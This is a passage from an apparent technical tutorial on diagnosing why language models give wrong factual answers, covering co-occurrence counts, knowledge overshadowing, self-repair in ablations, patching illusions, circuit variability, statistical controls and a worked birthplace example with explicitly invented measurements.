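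A count of zero may only mean that the corpus doesn't contain that exact wording. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that 41% of the key phrases in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, never appeared in the training corpus. For NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the figure was 55%. One of the missing phrases was "completion of tower of london", but the corpus may well contain the Tower's completion date in different wording.

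The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Suppose Chicago appears in 20% of the documents about Obama and 2% of all documents, while Honolulu appears in 5% and 0.1%. Chicago is four times as common as Honolulu in the documents about Obama, so raw counts would predict the wrong answer. But Chicago is only 10 times as common in those documents as in all documents, while Honolulu is 50 times as common, so pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of this ratio, would predict the right answer. The experimenter should choose the measure before looking at the counts, and compare the result with the results for other people whose birthplace the model gets right.

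Reading a sample of the documents can also help show whether the model learned a false statement or turned a true association into a false answer. A count would not distinguish documents that say Obama was born in Chicago from documents that say he worked there.

Counts from text other than the model's training data are weaker evidence. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it. This might mean that frequency hardly matters for the task, or that frequency in hospital notes poorly reflects frequency in the training data.

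A complete count of co-occurrences in the pretraining text can still miss the source of an error, because later training can add false associations. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied six open models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct final answers. A model sometimes wrote a false statement in its reasoning but still reached the right answer, so the reward reinforced the false statement too. The models' later recall of these statements on multiple-choice questions rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements that received no reward.

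It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the false statement before answering. One of the six models was Olmo 3 7B Think, from the family that researchers often use for corpus counts. A model that chooses a false statement from a list might not produce it unprompted, but the probability of generating these statements also rose sharply after the update that rewarded them. For a model with this kind of training, the experimenter should also test an earlier checkpoint, because pretraining counts alone can't explain an error that is absent there.

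### Do co-occurrence and facts occupy different layers?

Patching might identify learned co-occurrences if a model stored them in a separate part of the network. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found some evidence that models do this. They invented countries and cities, made each city famous for a real animal such as the lion, and taught the same facts to Llama 3 and Gemma models in two ways. One set of texts stated each fact directly, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The other only implied it, for example by giving several cities a colour and then saying which colour the capital has. In these texts, the right city appeared with the country no more often than the other cities did.

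Both versions of Llama 3 8B answered every simple question correctly. But the version trained on direct statements correctly answered only 38.8% of questions that required combining two facts, compared with 92.5% for the version trained on implied ones. It also gave the right city almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "is". The researchers concluded that direct statements had mostly taught it which words appear together.

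They then reset the fine-tuned weights to their original values, layer by layer. Resetting the middle layers removed the ability to answer simple questions learned from direct statements. Resetting the lowest third removed what the model had learned from implied statements. It also removed the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, whether it had learned from direct or implied statements.

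This doesn't mean that an error traced to the middle layers comes from co-occurrence. The experiment reset weights rather than patching activations, and the models had learned the facts by fine-tuning on a tiny dataset. Middle layers also contribute to enrichment and extraction in ordinary recall. The negation test is also hard to apply to the Obama example, because Obama wasn't born in Chicago. A model that gives "Chicago" a high probability after "Barack Obama was not born in the city of" may be handling the negation correctly.

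### Knowledge overshadowing

Co-occurrence can cause errors even if every training sentence is true. In knowledge overshadowing, a frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares much of its wording. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may name Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" has more influence on the answer than "singer" does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so the facts had no meaning outside the experiment. The frequent and rare sequences shared most of their tokens, but differed in a distinguishing part and in the answer. The researchers then measured how often a rare prompt produced the frequent answer, divided by how often the frequent prompts did. They varied the ratio $P$ of frequent to rare examples from 2:1 to 100:1, while keeping the model size and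 the relative length of the shared part fixed. The relative error rate followed

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. The rate also rose with model size and with the share of the prompt that the two facts had in common. This experiment is much stronger evidence of a data cause than a corpus count, because the researchers set the frequency themselves.

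*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to study the models' internals. Each prompt had four background tokens and one distinguishing token. In a group with a ratio of 5:1, five different distinguishing tokens led to one answer, and a sixth led to another. The researchers trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at ratios of 5:1, 25:1 and 100:1.

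The rate of overshadowing often approached 100% early in training and later fell to zero. At first, the frequent facts accounted for most of the training loss, so training mainly improved those. As their loss fell, the rare facts made up more of what remained, and the models began to learn them. Zhang and colleagues trained until their models converged and still found overshadowing, so the two studies don't fully agree. But if the error can disappear with more training on the same data, the frequency ratio alone doesn't determine whether it occurs. (At a fixed dataset size, a higher ratio also means fewer rare facts to learn, which makes the effect of the ratio harder to isolate.)

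Huang and colleagues then used gradients to extract a circuit from the model at different points in training, comparing rare prompts with frequent ones. They looked for heads that gave the distinguishing token more than 0.2 of their attention, an equal share among five tokens. Such heads appeared as overshadowing declined, and some disappeared when it increased. In one circuit, a head in layer 5 attended to the distinguishing token and passed information to that layer's MLP, and the rare answer overtook the frequent one at the same layer. This is consistent with overshadowing occurring when the model fails to attend to the distinguishing token, but a pattern across training doesn't prove that these heads caused the change.

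They also tried to correct errors by editing the circuit. They fine-tuned Pythia 410M on invented facts, chose prompts on which it gave the frequent answer, and removed connections from the network. For each prompt, they searched for the number of connections that most favoured the rare answer over the frequent one. In one case, the rare answer's probability rose from 7% to 51%, while the frequent answer's fell from 92% to 2%. In two others, the rare answer's probability rose from 18% to 46% and from 2% to 47%.

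The published evidence is four examples, with no overall success rate. In one of them, the columns for the full model and the circuit appear to be swapped. The search also optimized each circuit for the answer it was supposed to restore. A useful control would be to run the same search for an unrelated third answer. If that often succeeded too, the edit would be weak evidence about why the original error occurred.

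### When co-occurrence and failed selection are the same event

The overshadowing experiments show why "co-occurrence" and "failed selection" can both correctly describe the same error. Frequent examples strengthen one association during training. When the model answers, that association overrides weaker ones, and attention heads pass it to the output. So even if patching the heads corrects the answer, the error may still come from co-occurrence in the training data.

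To test whether co-occurrence causes the wrong answer, an experimenter has to change how often the person and the wrong city appear together in training while keeping the architecture fixed. They could fine-tune several copies of the same model on text about invented people. The text would state each person's birthplace equally often in every copy, but would mention the city where the person works 1, 5 or 25 times, depending on the copy. More mentions would also make the person more familiar to the model, so the experimenter should add neutral sentences to keep the total number of mentions of each person the same in every copy.

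If the model gives the work city as the birthplace more often when the text mentions that city more, frequency contributes to the error. If the error rate stays the same, even when the text mentions both cities equally often, the heads may be failing for another reason.

The experimenter can then use runs of one copy as a reference for another, as Pham and colleagues did with the clean copies. On the same prompt, the experimenter would insert the heads' attention weights from the copy trained on few work-city mentions into the copy trained on many. If the patched copy then gives the birthplace, the frequency affected the answer by changing where the heads attended, and both descriptions apply. If the error remains, the extra mentions may have changed what the MLP layers wrote into the subject vector, which the experimenter can test by patching those outputs in the same way.

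## How the interventions mislead, and the controls that show it

In all of these tests, the experimenter infers a component's role in an error from how much an intervention changes the answer. This inference can produce both false negatives and false positives. Removing a head that helped produce "Chicago" may have almost no effect, because other components make up for the loss. Patching a direction that the model doesn't normally use for birthplaces may still change the answer. A result that holds for one set of prompts may also fail to hold for another.

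### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes a component, later components often change their outputs and partly restore the original answer. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important attention head look irrelevant.

In an invented example, two heads, A and B, can each bring "Chicago" to the last token, but B writes very little while A's output is present. The score is the logit of Honolulu minus the logit of Chicago.

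| Heads removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | |
| A | −2.8 | +0.2 |
| B | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| A and B | +1.0 | +4.0 |

Removing both heads changes the score by 4.0 and makes Honolulu the more probable answer, but the effects of removing each one alone add up to only 0.3. Someone who removed one head at a time would therefore conclude that neither contributed much to the error.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in factual recall. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each attention layer added directly to the logit of the model's answer, then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts. If nothing compensated, the logit should fall by at least the amount the layer had added, but for most prompts and layers it fell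 by less.

In their examples, a later attention layer added more to the answer's logit after the ablation. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

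We can't correct for this by simply scaling up every ablation result. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit.

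Part of the effect comes from normalization. Before predicting, the model divides the final vector by a factor proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor shrinks and everything that remains becomes slightly larger. If the factor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which is enough to hide the loss of a head that added 0.3. A logit difference of 3 would grow by only 0.06, which is another reason to prefer the logit difference as the score. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend holding the factor at its original value during an ablation and avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the vector's length most.

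*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) traces the compensation in Llama 3.1 8B to the same three sources: less suppression, more output from backup heads, and normalization. But in the same paper, removing half of the eligible heads at random produced total repair that varied around zero, so an experimenter can't assume that self-repair explains every small effect.

### Finding the backups

A head that adds a lot directly to the wrong answer but has little effect when removed may have backups. Removing heads in pairs could reveal them, but GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads form 719,400 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster search. The experimenter chooses the suspected heads, then measures the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the suspected heads in place and once without them. A backup has a larger effect when the suspected heads are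 gone. In the example above, B's effect grows from 0.1 to 3.8 when A is removed. With one suspected head in GPT-2 XL, this search takes about 2,400 runs.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small and the John and Mary task. Three heads, known as name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. When the researchers also removed the backups, the drop was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

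Their method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score calculated only from the intact model. AtP\*, an improved form of attribution patching, did almost as well (0.938) when they ran it with and without the name movers and compared the estimates. Running AtP\* twice is therefore a practical way to find backups in a larger model.

Removing enough heads will change any answer, so the experimenter also needs to show that these particular heads matter. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.40, no better than chance, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

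Comparing the two directions of patching can also reveal compensation. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the same task using activations from prompts with different names. Restoring one name mover in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. They call the gap between the two effects an interaction, because it measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

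Their results also complicate the idea of a backup head. One known backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, but three others had almost the same effect with or without the name movers, so they were contributing all along. Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted activations from another prompt, whereas Gong and colleagues used ablation, so whether a head counts as a backup may depend on how the experimenter removes the other heads.

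Patching more heads at once doesn't always have a larger effect. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while corrupting only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The remaining heads supported the right name while the circuit was intact, but switched to the wrong name when the circuit was corrupted. Testing small sets of suspected heads is better than removing whole layers and assuming the result is an upper limit on the effect.

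### Did the compensation exist before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent compensation by "backup" components is already present in the intact model, rather than starting when another component fails. They asked four chat models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

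Instead of removing the signal in these neurons all at once, they weakened it in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed. For 68 of them, the contribution changed in proportion to the signal:

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal that separates true from false is gone, and −1 when the signal has the value for the opposite verdict. The constants $b$ and $\gamma$ belong to the later component. If $b$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, for example, the component lowers the score by 0.3 in the normal run but raises it by 0.2 when the signal is gone. The component then seems to compensate for the missing signal, although its response to the signal hasn't changed.

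The lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues found 52 components that worked against the signal and 16 that reinforced it. They had chosen components whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so these counts don't measure how common opposing components are in general. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they tested followed the same rule.

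On this account, a component that seems to take over after an ablation may already have been affecting the wrong answer in the failed run. The experimenter can check by recording the component's direct contribution to both cities before removing anything. The experimenter can also weaken the suspected head by half. A component that becomes active only once the head is weak enough would probably respond abruptly at some point, while one that was already offsetting the head would respond steadily.

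### Dormant pathways

An experimenter can patch a single direction in an activation instead of the whole activation, usually to isolate one piece of information such as a birthplace. But the patch can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a component outputs three numbers. The number $a_1$ records the birthplace, but no later layer reads it. The number $a_2$ is zero for every subject, although later layers would respond strongly if it weren't. The number $a_3$ also records the birthplace, and later layers do read it. The answer score is

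$$S = 4a_2 + a_3$$

The output is (0, 0, 0) in the failed run and (1, 0, 1) in the reference run. Patching the whole output raises the score by 1, entirely through $a_3$. Now suppose the experimenter patches only the direction halfway between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which is $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The change along this direction is

$$d\,(d \cdot \delta) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0\right)$$

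The patch raises the score by 2, twice as much as patching the whole output does. It uses the difference in $a_1$, which has no effect on the answer, to activate $a_2$, which is normally zero. Patching $a_1$ or $a_2$ separately would do nothing.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and called it an interpretability illusion. In one example, on factual recall, they trained a single direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL so that patching it would make the model give another subject's answer. This often worked, even in layers where patching the entire activation had little effect. It mostly stopped working when they kept only the part of the direction that could affect the layer's output. They also linked such patches to small edits of the model's weights, which could explain why researchers can edit a fact at layers where causal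 tracing gives little evidence of it.

A direction trained to turn "Chicago" into "Honolulu" could therefore succeed even if it had nothing to do with the original error. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this interpretation of the experiments is disputed. Their own work, from November 2026, explains more generally why a trained direction can have a larger effect than the activation that contains it.

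They proved that if an experimenter splits an activation into parts at right angles to each other and patches each part separately, the changes in the score add up, to first order, to the change from patching the whole activation. In the example, the rest of the change is (½, −½, 1), which would lower the score by 1, so the two effects, +2 and −1, add up to the whole effect of +1. One part's effect can exceed the whole effect only if the rest would move the score in the opposite direction, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the birthplace more cleanly.

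Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces the reference run's answer. They began with the model's final vector, where patching the whole vector is equivalent to replacing the prompt. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, on a movie-review task, patching one trained direction had three times the effect of patching the whole vector. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a task about which language people speak in a city, patching the trained direction had a larger effect than patching the whole vector on all 100 test pairs.

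Most of the excess came from the training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, rewards the direction for making the reference answer more probable, with no upper limit on the effect. When the researchers instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt, the excess almost disappeared across 14 models. Directions trained with cross-entropy also had effects at places in the network where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

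The control is to patch the whole activation at the same place and report both effects. The experimenter should treat any effect beyond that of the whole patch as a product of training unless other evidence shows that the model uses that direction. The comparison is less exact at a single token in the middle of the network, because another token may carry the same information and hide the effect of the whole patch. To allow for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each place together with another part of the sentence.

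### Results that change with the prompts

Two experimenters can use the same model and method and still identify different components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found large variation even with exact patching. When they patched individual connections in GPT-2 small on different prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. A connection with an average effect of 1 could easily have an effect of 0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another.

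The connection matters more on some prompts than on others. This variation isn't measurement noise, since repeating an exact patch on the same pair of prompts gives the same result. Attribution patching increased the relative variation, so the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then extracted whole circuits with attribution patching and integrated gradients. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

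| What changed between extractions | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Two circuits with 100 connections each share about 72 of them at an index of 0.561 and about 88 at 0.79. Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and typically leaves out more than a third of the original prompts, which may be why it gave the lowest overlap. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamples.

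The method's settings also mattered. In an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, two circuits found using different ways of combining scores across prompts and different replacement activations had an overlap of only 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 0.36. Yet both circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of the prompts. Circuits can therefore have little overlap and still reproduce the model's behaviour about equally well by this measure.

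Some of the variation comes from the wording of the prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group but hardly any between them.

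This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts in the earlier study. But Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts before extracting a circuit, and such an average may look stable even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also developed a scoring method that weights the gradient at each step by how much the activation changed during that step. It made circuits at least as stable as before when they resampled the prompts, but it doesn't remove the differences between templates.

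If the reference is a rewording that the model answers correctly, patching from it could reveal a difference in wording rather than the cause of the factual error. The model may use different heads for "Barack Obama's birthplace is the city of" than for "Barack Obama was born in the city of", even when it answers both correctly for other people. To measure how much the wording matters, the experimenter can patch between the same two wordings for people whose birthplaces the model gives correctly in both.

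Different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In the copying experiment by Makou and colleagues, circuits for common and rare tokens shared a core that accounted for nearly all of the performance in most models. When the researchers added connections found in only one frequency group's circuit to this core, performance on the other groups improved 81% to 97% as much as performance on that group. In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits from the same group overlapped by 0.385 on average, hardly more than the 0.366 for circuits from different groups.

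To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models on two rules that relied on different components, and the tests found separate mechanisms. But the main experiment varied only token frequency, so it doesn't show that circuits for different sentence templates are interchangeable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher give one example of a circuit that was found on one prompt and meant to encourage plural verbs, but encouraged singular verbs on another prompt.

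An experimenter who gets different lists of heads from two sets of prompts should test each list on the other set. If intervening on either list corrects the answer equally well on both sets, the differences between the lists probably don't matter for the diagnosis. If each list works only on the prompts it came from, the cause of the error may depend on the wording.

### Averages that describe no error

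Research on factual errors usually reports averages over many prompts. Suppose an experimenter patches activations on ten prompts where the model gave the wrong birthplace, and records how much of the score each patch recovers.

| | Restore MLP outputs at the name | Restore attention outputs at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Errors 1 to 5 | 80% | 0% |
| Errors 6 to 10 | 0% | 80% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

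The two steps don't contribute equally to any of the ten errors, although the averages make it look as if they do in a typical one. Repairing the attention heads might fix five errors and leave the others unchanged. The averages would be the same if both steps contributed to every error, with 40% recovery from each patch on every prompt. Plotting one point per error, with the two recoveries on the two axes, would distinguish these cases.

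Effects with opposite signs are even easier to miss. A head that raises the score by 2 on half the errors and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Averages can also create a trend that doesn't exist within any group, which is called Simpson's paradox. Makou and colleagues found it in 47 of 80 comparisons between how circuits looked and how they performed.

### Cut-offs, circular labels and too many tests

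Sorting errors into types usually requires a cut-off. Yu and colleagues use the top 1% of the vocabulary, and Cheang and colleagues use the average shift of correct answers. Moving the cut-off moves errors from one type to the other, so an experimenter who chooses it after seeing the results can obtain almost any split.

Makou and colleagues avoided this when choosing how many connections to remove from their circuits. They set the threshold on a separate control condition, applied it unchanged to the others and measured performance on new prompts. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but their main measure of transfer by at most 5.5 percentage points. For factual errors, the experimenter could set the cut-off using invented names and well-known facts, then report how the split changes when the cut-off is halved or doubled.

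Circular labels are harder to notice. Suppose an experimenter calls an error an "attention error" if patching the attention outputs has a larger effect than patching the MLP outputs, and an "MLP error" otherwise. Attention will then have the larger average effect among the "attention errors", whatever caused the errors.

This artefact can be large. Suppose both effects are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. After sorting, the larger effect averages $1 + 1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.56, and the smaller one averages about 0.44. The groups would appear to show a more than threefold difference between the components, although the data contain only random variation. The experimenter can avoid this by assigning the labels with one reference run and measuring the effects with another. It is better still to assign the labels with a different kind of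 measurement, as Yu and colleagues did when they sorted errors with the logit lens and tested them with patching.

Testing many components on a few prompts also produces false findings. If the effect of each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads were equally likely to be positive or negative on each prompt, about 37 of them would raise the score on all five of five prompts by chance:

$$1200 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 37.5$$

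With 20 prompts, the expected number would be about 0.001. An exact patch still gives the correct effect for each prompt, so this isn't a problem for a claim about a single run, but it is for the conclusion that a head generally causes birthplace errors. A simple remedy is to test the chosen heads on new prompts. The alternative is to correct statistically for the number of tests, as Ahmad and colleagues did for their 81 components.

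### A checklist of controls

Before attributing an error to particular components, the experimenter should run these checks:

1. Patch matched random components. They should come from similar layers, be equal in number and change the model's output by a similar amount. Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same size, but most random connections in a large network do very little, so this is an easy test to pass. The match on damage and depth that Gong and colleagues used is much stricter. If the matched components also restore "Honolulu", the original ones probably have no special role.
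2. Patch from one wrong run into another. A rewording that also produces "Chicago" is a good source, because it brings in different activations without the successful recall. If this corrects the answer as often as a patch from a successful run, the disturbance itself is probably responsible.
3. Test on held-out prompts. Choose the components using some of the birthplace errors, write down the expected result, then patch the same components on errors about other people. The held-out set should include at least one new wording, since components found with one template may not matter for another.
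4. Use several reference runs. With five successful rewordings, for example, a component should change the score in the same direction in all or nearly all of them. If only one rewording works, the effect may come from something peculiar to that sentence.
5. Report an interval over prompts. Akarlar's best layer corrected 8 of 24 hallucinated runs, or 33%. If the 24 trials were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 18% to 53%. They came from only eight prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. To account for this, resample whole prompts, keeping all the trials for each prompt together, and recalculate the correction rate each time.

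## A worked diagnosis, and how to confirm it

Suppose a model gives the wrong birthplace for Brenda Johnston (whom hardly anyone has written about), Marie Curie and Barack Obama. All the measurements here are invented. Because all three questions are about birthplaces, the experimenter can calibrate the attention-blocking test once. Blocking attention to the name shifts the prediction by 0.01 to 0.05 (in JS divergence) for made-up people, and by 0.15 to 0.60 for famous people whose birthplaces the model gets right.

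The experimenter then makes two patches in each failed run. The first replaces the early MLP outputs at the last token of the name. The second replaces only the attention weights from the end of the prompt to the name, in a group of late heads, with those from the reference run. The percentages below are recovered shares, where 100% means that the patch raises the answer score to its value in the reference run.

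| Invented measurements | Brenda Johnston | Marie Curie | Barack Obama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Portland | London | Chicago |
| Right answer | Toledo | Warsaw | Honolulu |
| Reference run | Someone else born in Toledo | Successful rewording | Successful rewording |
| Shift from blocking the name | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Best rank of the right answer at the name (of 50,000 tokens) | 6,200 | 15 | 30 |
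| Recovered by early MLP outputs | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Recovered by late heads' attention weights | 2% | 70% | 40% |
| Documents about the person that mention the wrong city | 0 of 3 | 8% | 20% |
| Documents about the person that mention the right city | 0 of 3 | 30% | 5% |

### Three wrong birthplaces

Johnston's name hardly affects the answer. None of 30 rewordings produces Toledo, and the model also gets her profession and employer wrong. Toledo ranks about as low at her name as at the names of people with no connection to the city.

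No rewording succeeded, so the experimenter uses a run about the actress Katie Holmes, who was born in Toledo, as the reference. The answer score is −3 in the failed run and +2 in the Holmes run. Patching the early MLP outputs from the Holmes run into the failed run raises its score to +0.5, which recovers 3.5 of the 5 points between the two runs, or 70%. Like the Bruno Mars patch, this one supplied the answer from the reference run, so it only looks like a repair of the enrichment step. Making the late heads attend more to Johnston's name barely changes the score, as we would expect if there is no birthplace there to read.

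The diagnosis is that the model is unfamiliar with the subject. If it also answers "Portland" for made-up names, the wording of the question is probably why it gives that city.

The first test alone isn't enough to show that Curie is unfamiliar to the model. Her shift is also within the range for made-up people, but Warsaw ranks 15th at her name, compared with about 3,000th at other people's names, and the model answers correctly when the prompt is "Marie Curie's birthplace is the city of". That prompt and the original both begin with her name, so the vectors at "Curie" are identical and the MLP patch can't change anything.

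Copying the attention weights raises the score from −1.5 to +2, against +3.5 in the reference run. An equally large change to other heads in the same layers recovers only 4% of the gap. Documents about Curie mention Warsaw far more often than London, so there is no reason to suspect that co-occurrence with London caused the error. The diagnosis is a failed selection, in which the heads read too little from her name and a city favoured by the question's wording scored higher than the correct one.

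The answer "Chicago" depends heavily on Obama's name. The reference prompt is "The city where Barack Obama was born is", which the model completes with "Honolulu". In this prompt, part of the question comes before the name, so the vectors at "Obama" can differ between the prompts, and the MLP patch recovers 10%. Patching the attention weights recovers 40%, which raises the score from −2 to −0.4 but still leaves "Chicago" ahead.

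Chicago appears in four times as many documents about Obama as Honolulu does. When the model gets a politician's birthplace right, the most frequently mentioned other city rarely appears in more than twice as many documents about that politician as the birthplace does. The model also answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama's parents met. There is evidence for both failed selection and co-occurrence, so the diagnosis is mixed.

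### The decision table

These cases suggest the following rules, where a shift is small if it falls within the range for made-up people and large if it falls within the range for correct answers about famous people.

| Blocking the name | Right answer at the name | Restoring late heads' attention | Corpus | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | Ranks no higher than for other people | Little effect | Few mentions of the subject | Unfamiliar subject |
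| Any shift | Ranks much higher than for other people | Right answer returns | Wrong answer not unusually common with the subject | Failed selection |
| Large shift | Any rank | Little effect | Wrong answer unusually common with the subject | Co-occurrence |
| Large shift | Ranks much higher than for other people | Part or all of the score returns | Wrong answer unusually common with the subject | Mixed |
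| Any other pattern, a missing test or a failed control | | | | Undetermined |

The table covers only co-occurrence with the subject. Testing for an association with the question's wording requires the prompt changes described earlier. The last row will probably apply often. For example, if nobody can search the training data of the model that answered "Chicago", the patches still partly support failed selection, but the role of co-occurrence remains undetermined.

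The table combines tests that researchers developed separately, and no published study appears to have validated a three-way classification of this kind. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists knowledge overshadowing, insufficient knowledge representation and failed extraction as separate causes, which is close to the division used here. But listing the causes separately doesn't show that a procedure can distinguish them.

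The schemes that include a test each sort errors into two groups, but they would group these three errors differently. Cheang and colleagues' rule would class Johnston and Curie as unassociated hallucinations, because neither shift exceeds the average for correct answers. Yu and colleagues' rule would class Curie and Obama as extraction hallucinations, because their correct answers rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary.

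Kim and colleagues would also group the Curie and Obama errors together, because rewording corrects both. They suggest that confabulations, their other group, result from absent or inaccessible memory, so calling an error a confabulation doesn't establish whether the subject is unfamiliar or the fact is stored but no rewording retrieves it.

Using several tests separates all three cases, but each added test can also be wrong. If each of the four tests is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four are right for only about 66% of the model's wrong answers.

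### Testing the procedure on planted causes

The best way to measure how often the procedure is right is to test it on errors whose causes are already known. An experimenter can create such errors by controlling what a model learns, then have someone who doesn't know the causes diagnose them.

Suppose the procedure is tested on 100 errors caused by a planted failure of selection and 100 caused by a planted co-occurrence. If it diagnoses failed selection in 80 of the first group and 50 of the second, it has found 80% of the selection failures, but only 62% of those diagnoses (80 of 130) are correct. The results should therefore include the false diagnoses and the undetermined cases, as well as the share of each cause that the procedure found.

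The experiment in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* can be used to plant two of the causes, unfamiliarity and co-occurrence. The paper trained small models on 10,000 invented people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. At $\rho = 0$, an error about a person missing from the training data can only come from unfamiliarity. At $\rho = 0.9$, the person is still unfamiliar but the surname strongly suggests an answer, so both causes apply, and the decision table has no row for this combination. If the experimenter counts how often the surname appears with the wrong answer, the procedure should return "co-occurrence". Counting the full name instead would leave the case undetermined, because the full name never appears in the training data.

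This would be a hard test for attention blocking. As $\rho$ rises, the answer depends more on the surname, so the shift should grow even though the model has never seen the person. The researchers tested several ways of detecting errors, including classifiers trained on activations, but didn't test a diagnosis of causes. Most of the detection methods worked much worse at high $\rho$. Refusal tuning also became less effective, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

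Failed selection is harder to plant, because changing the training data doesn't determine which component will fail. An experimenter could start with a model that answers correctly and fine-tune only the query weights of a few attention heads until the model fails on one wording. The stored facts would stay intact, and the experimenter would know which heads were at fault. Natural faults may involve many more components, so the diagnostic procedure would probably do better on this test than on real errors.

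### Errors caused by learning new facts

Two studies from 2025 each trained a model on facts about invented people, then on facts about people it had not seen before. In both, the further training made the model worse at recalling facts about the first group, but the studies reached different conclusions about what that training changed inside the model.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about 1,000 of those people and tested it on the other 1,000. To create the fault, they replaced the fine-tuning questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people whose biographies the model had never seen.

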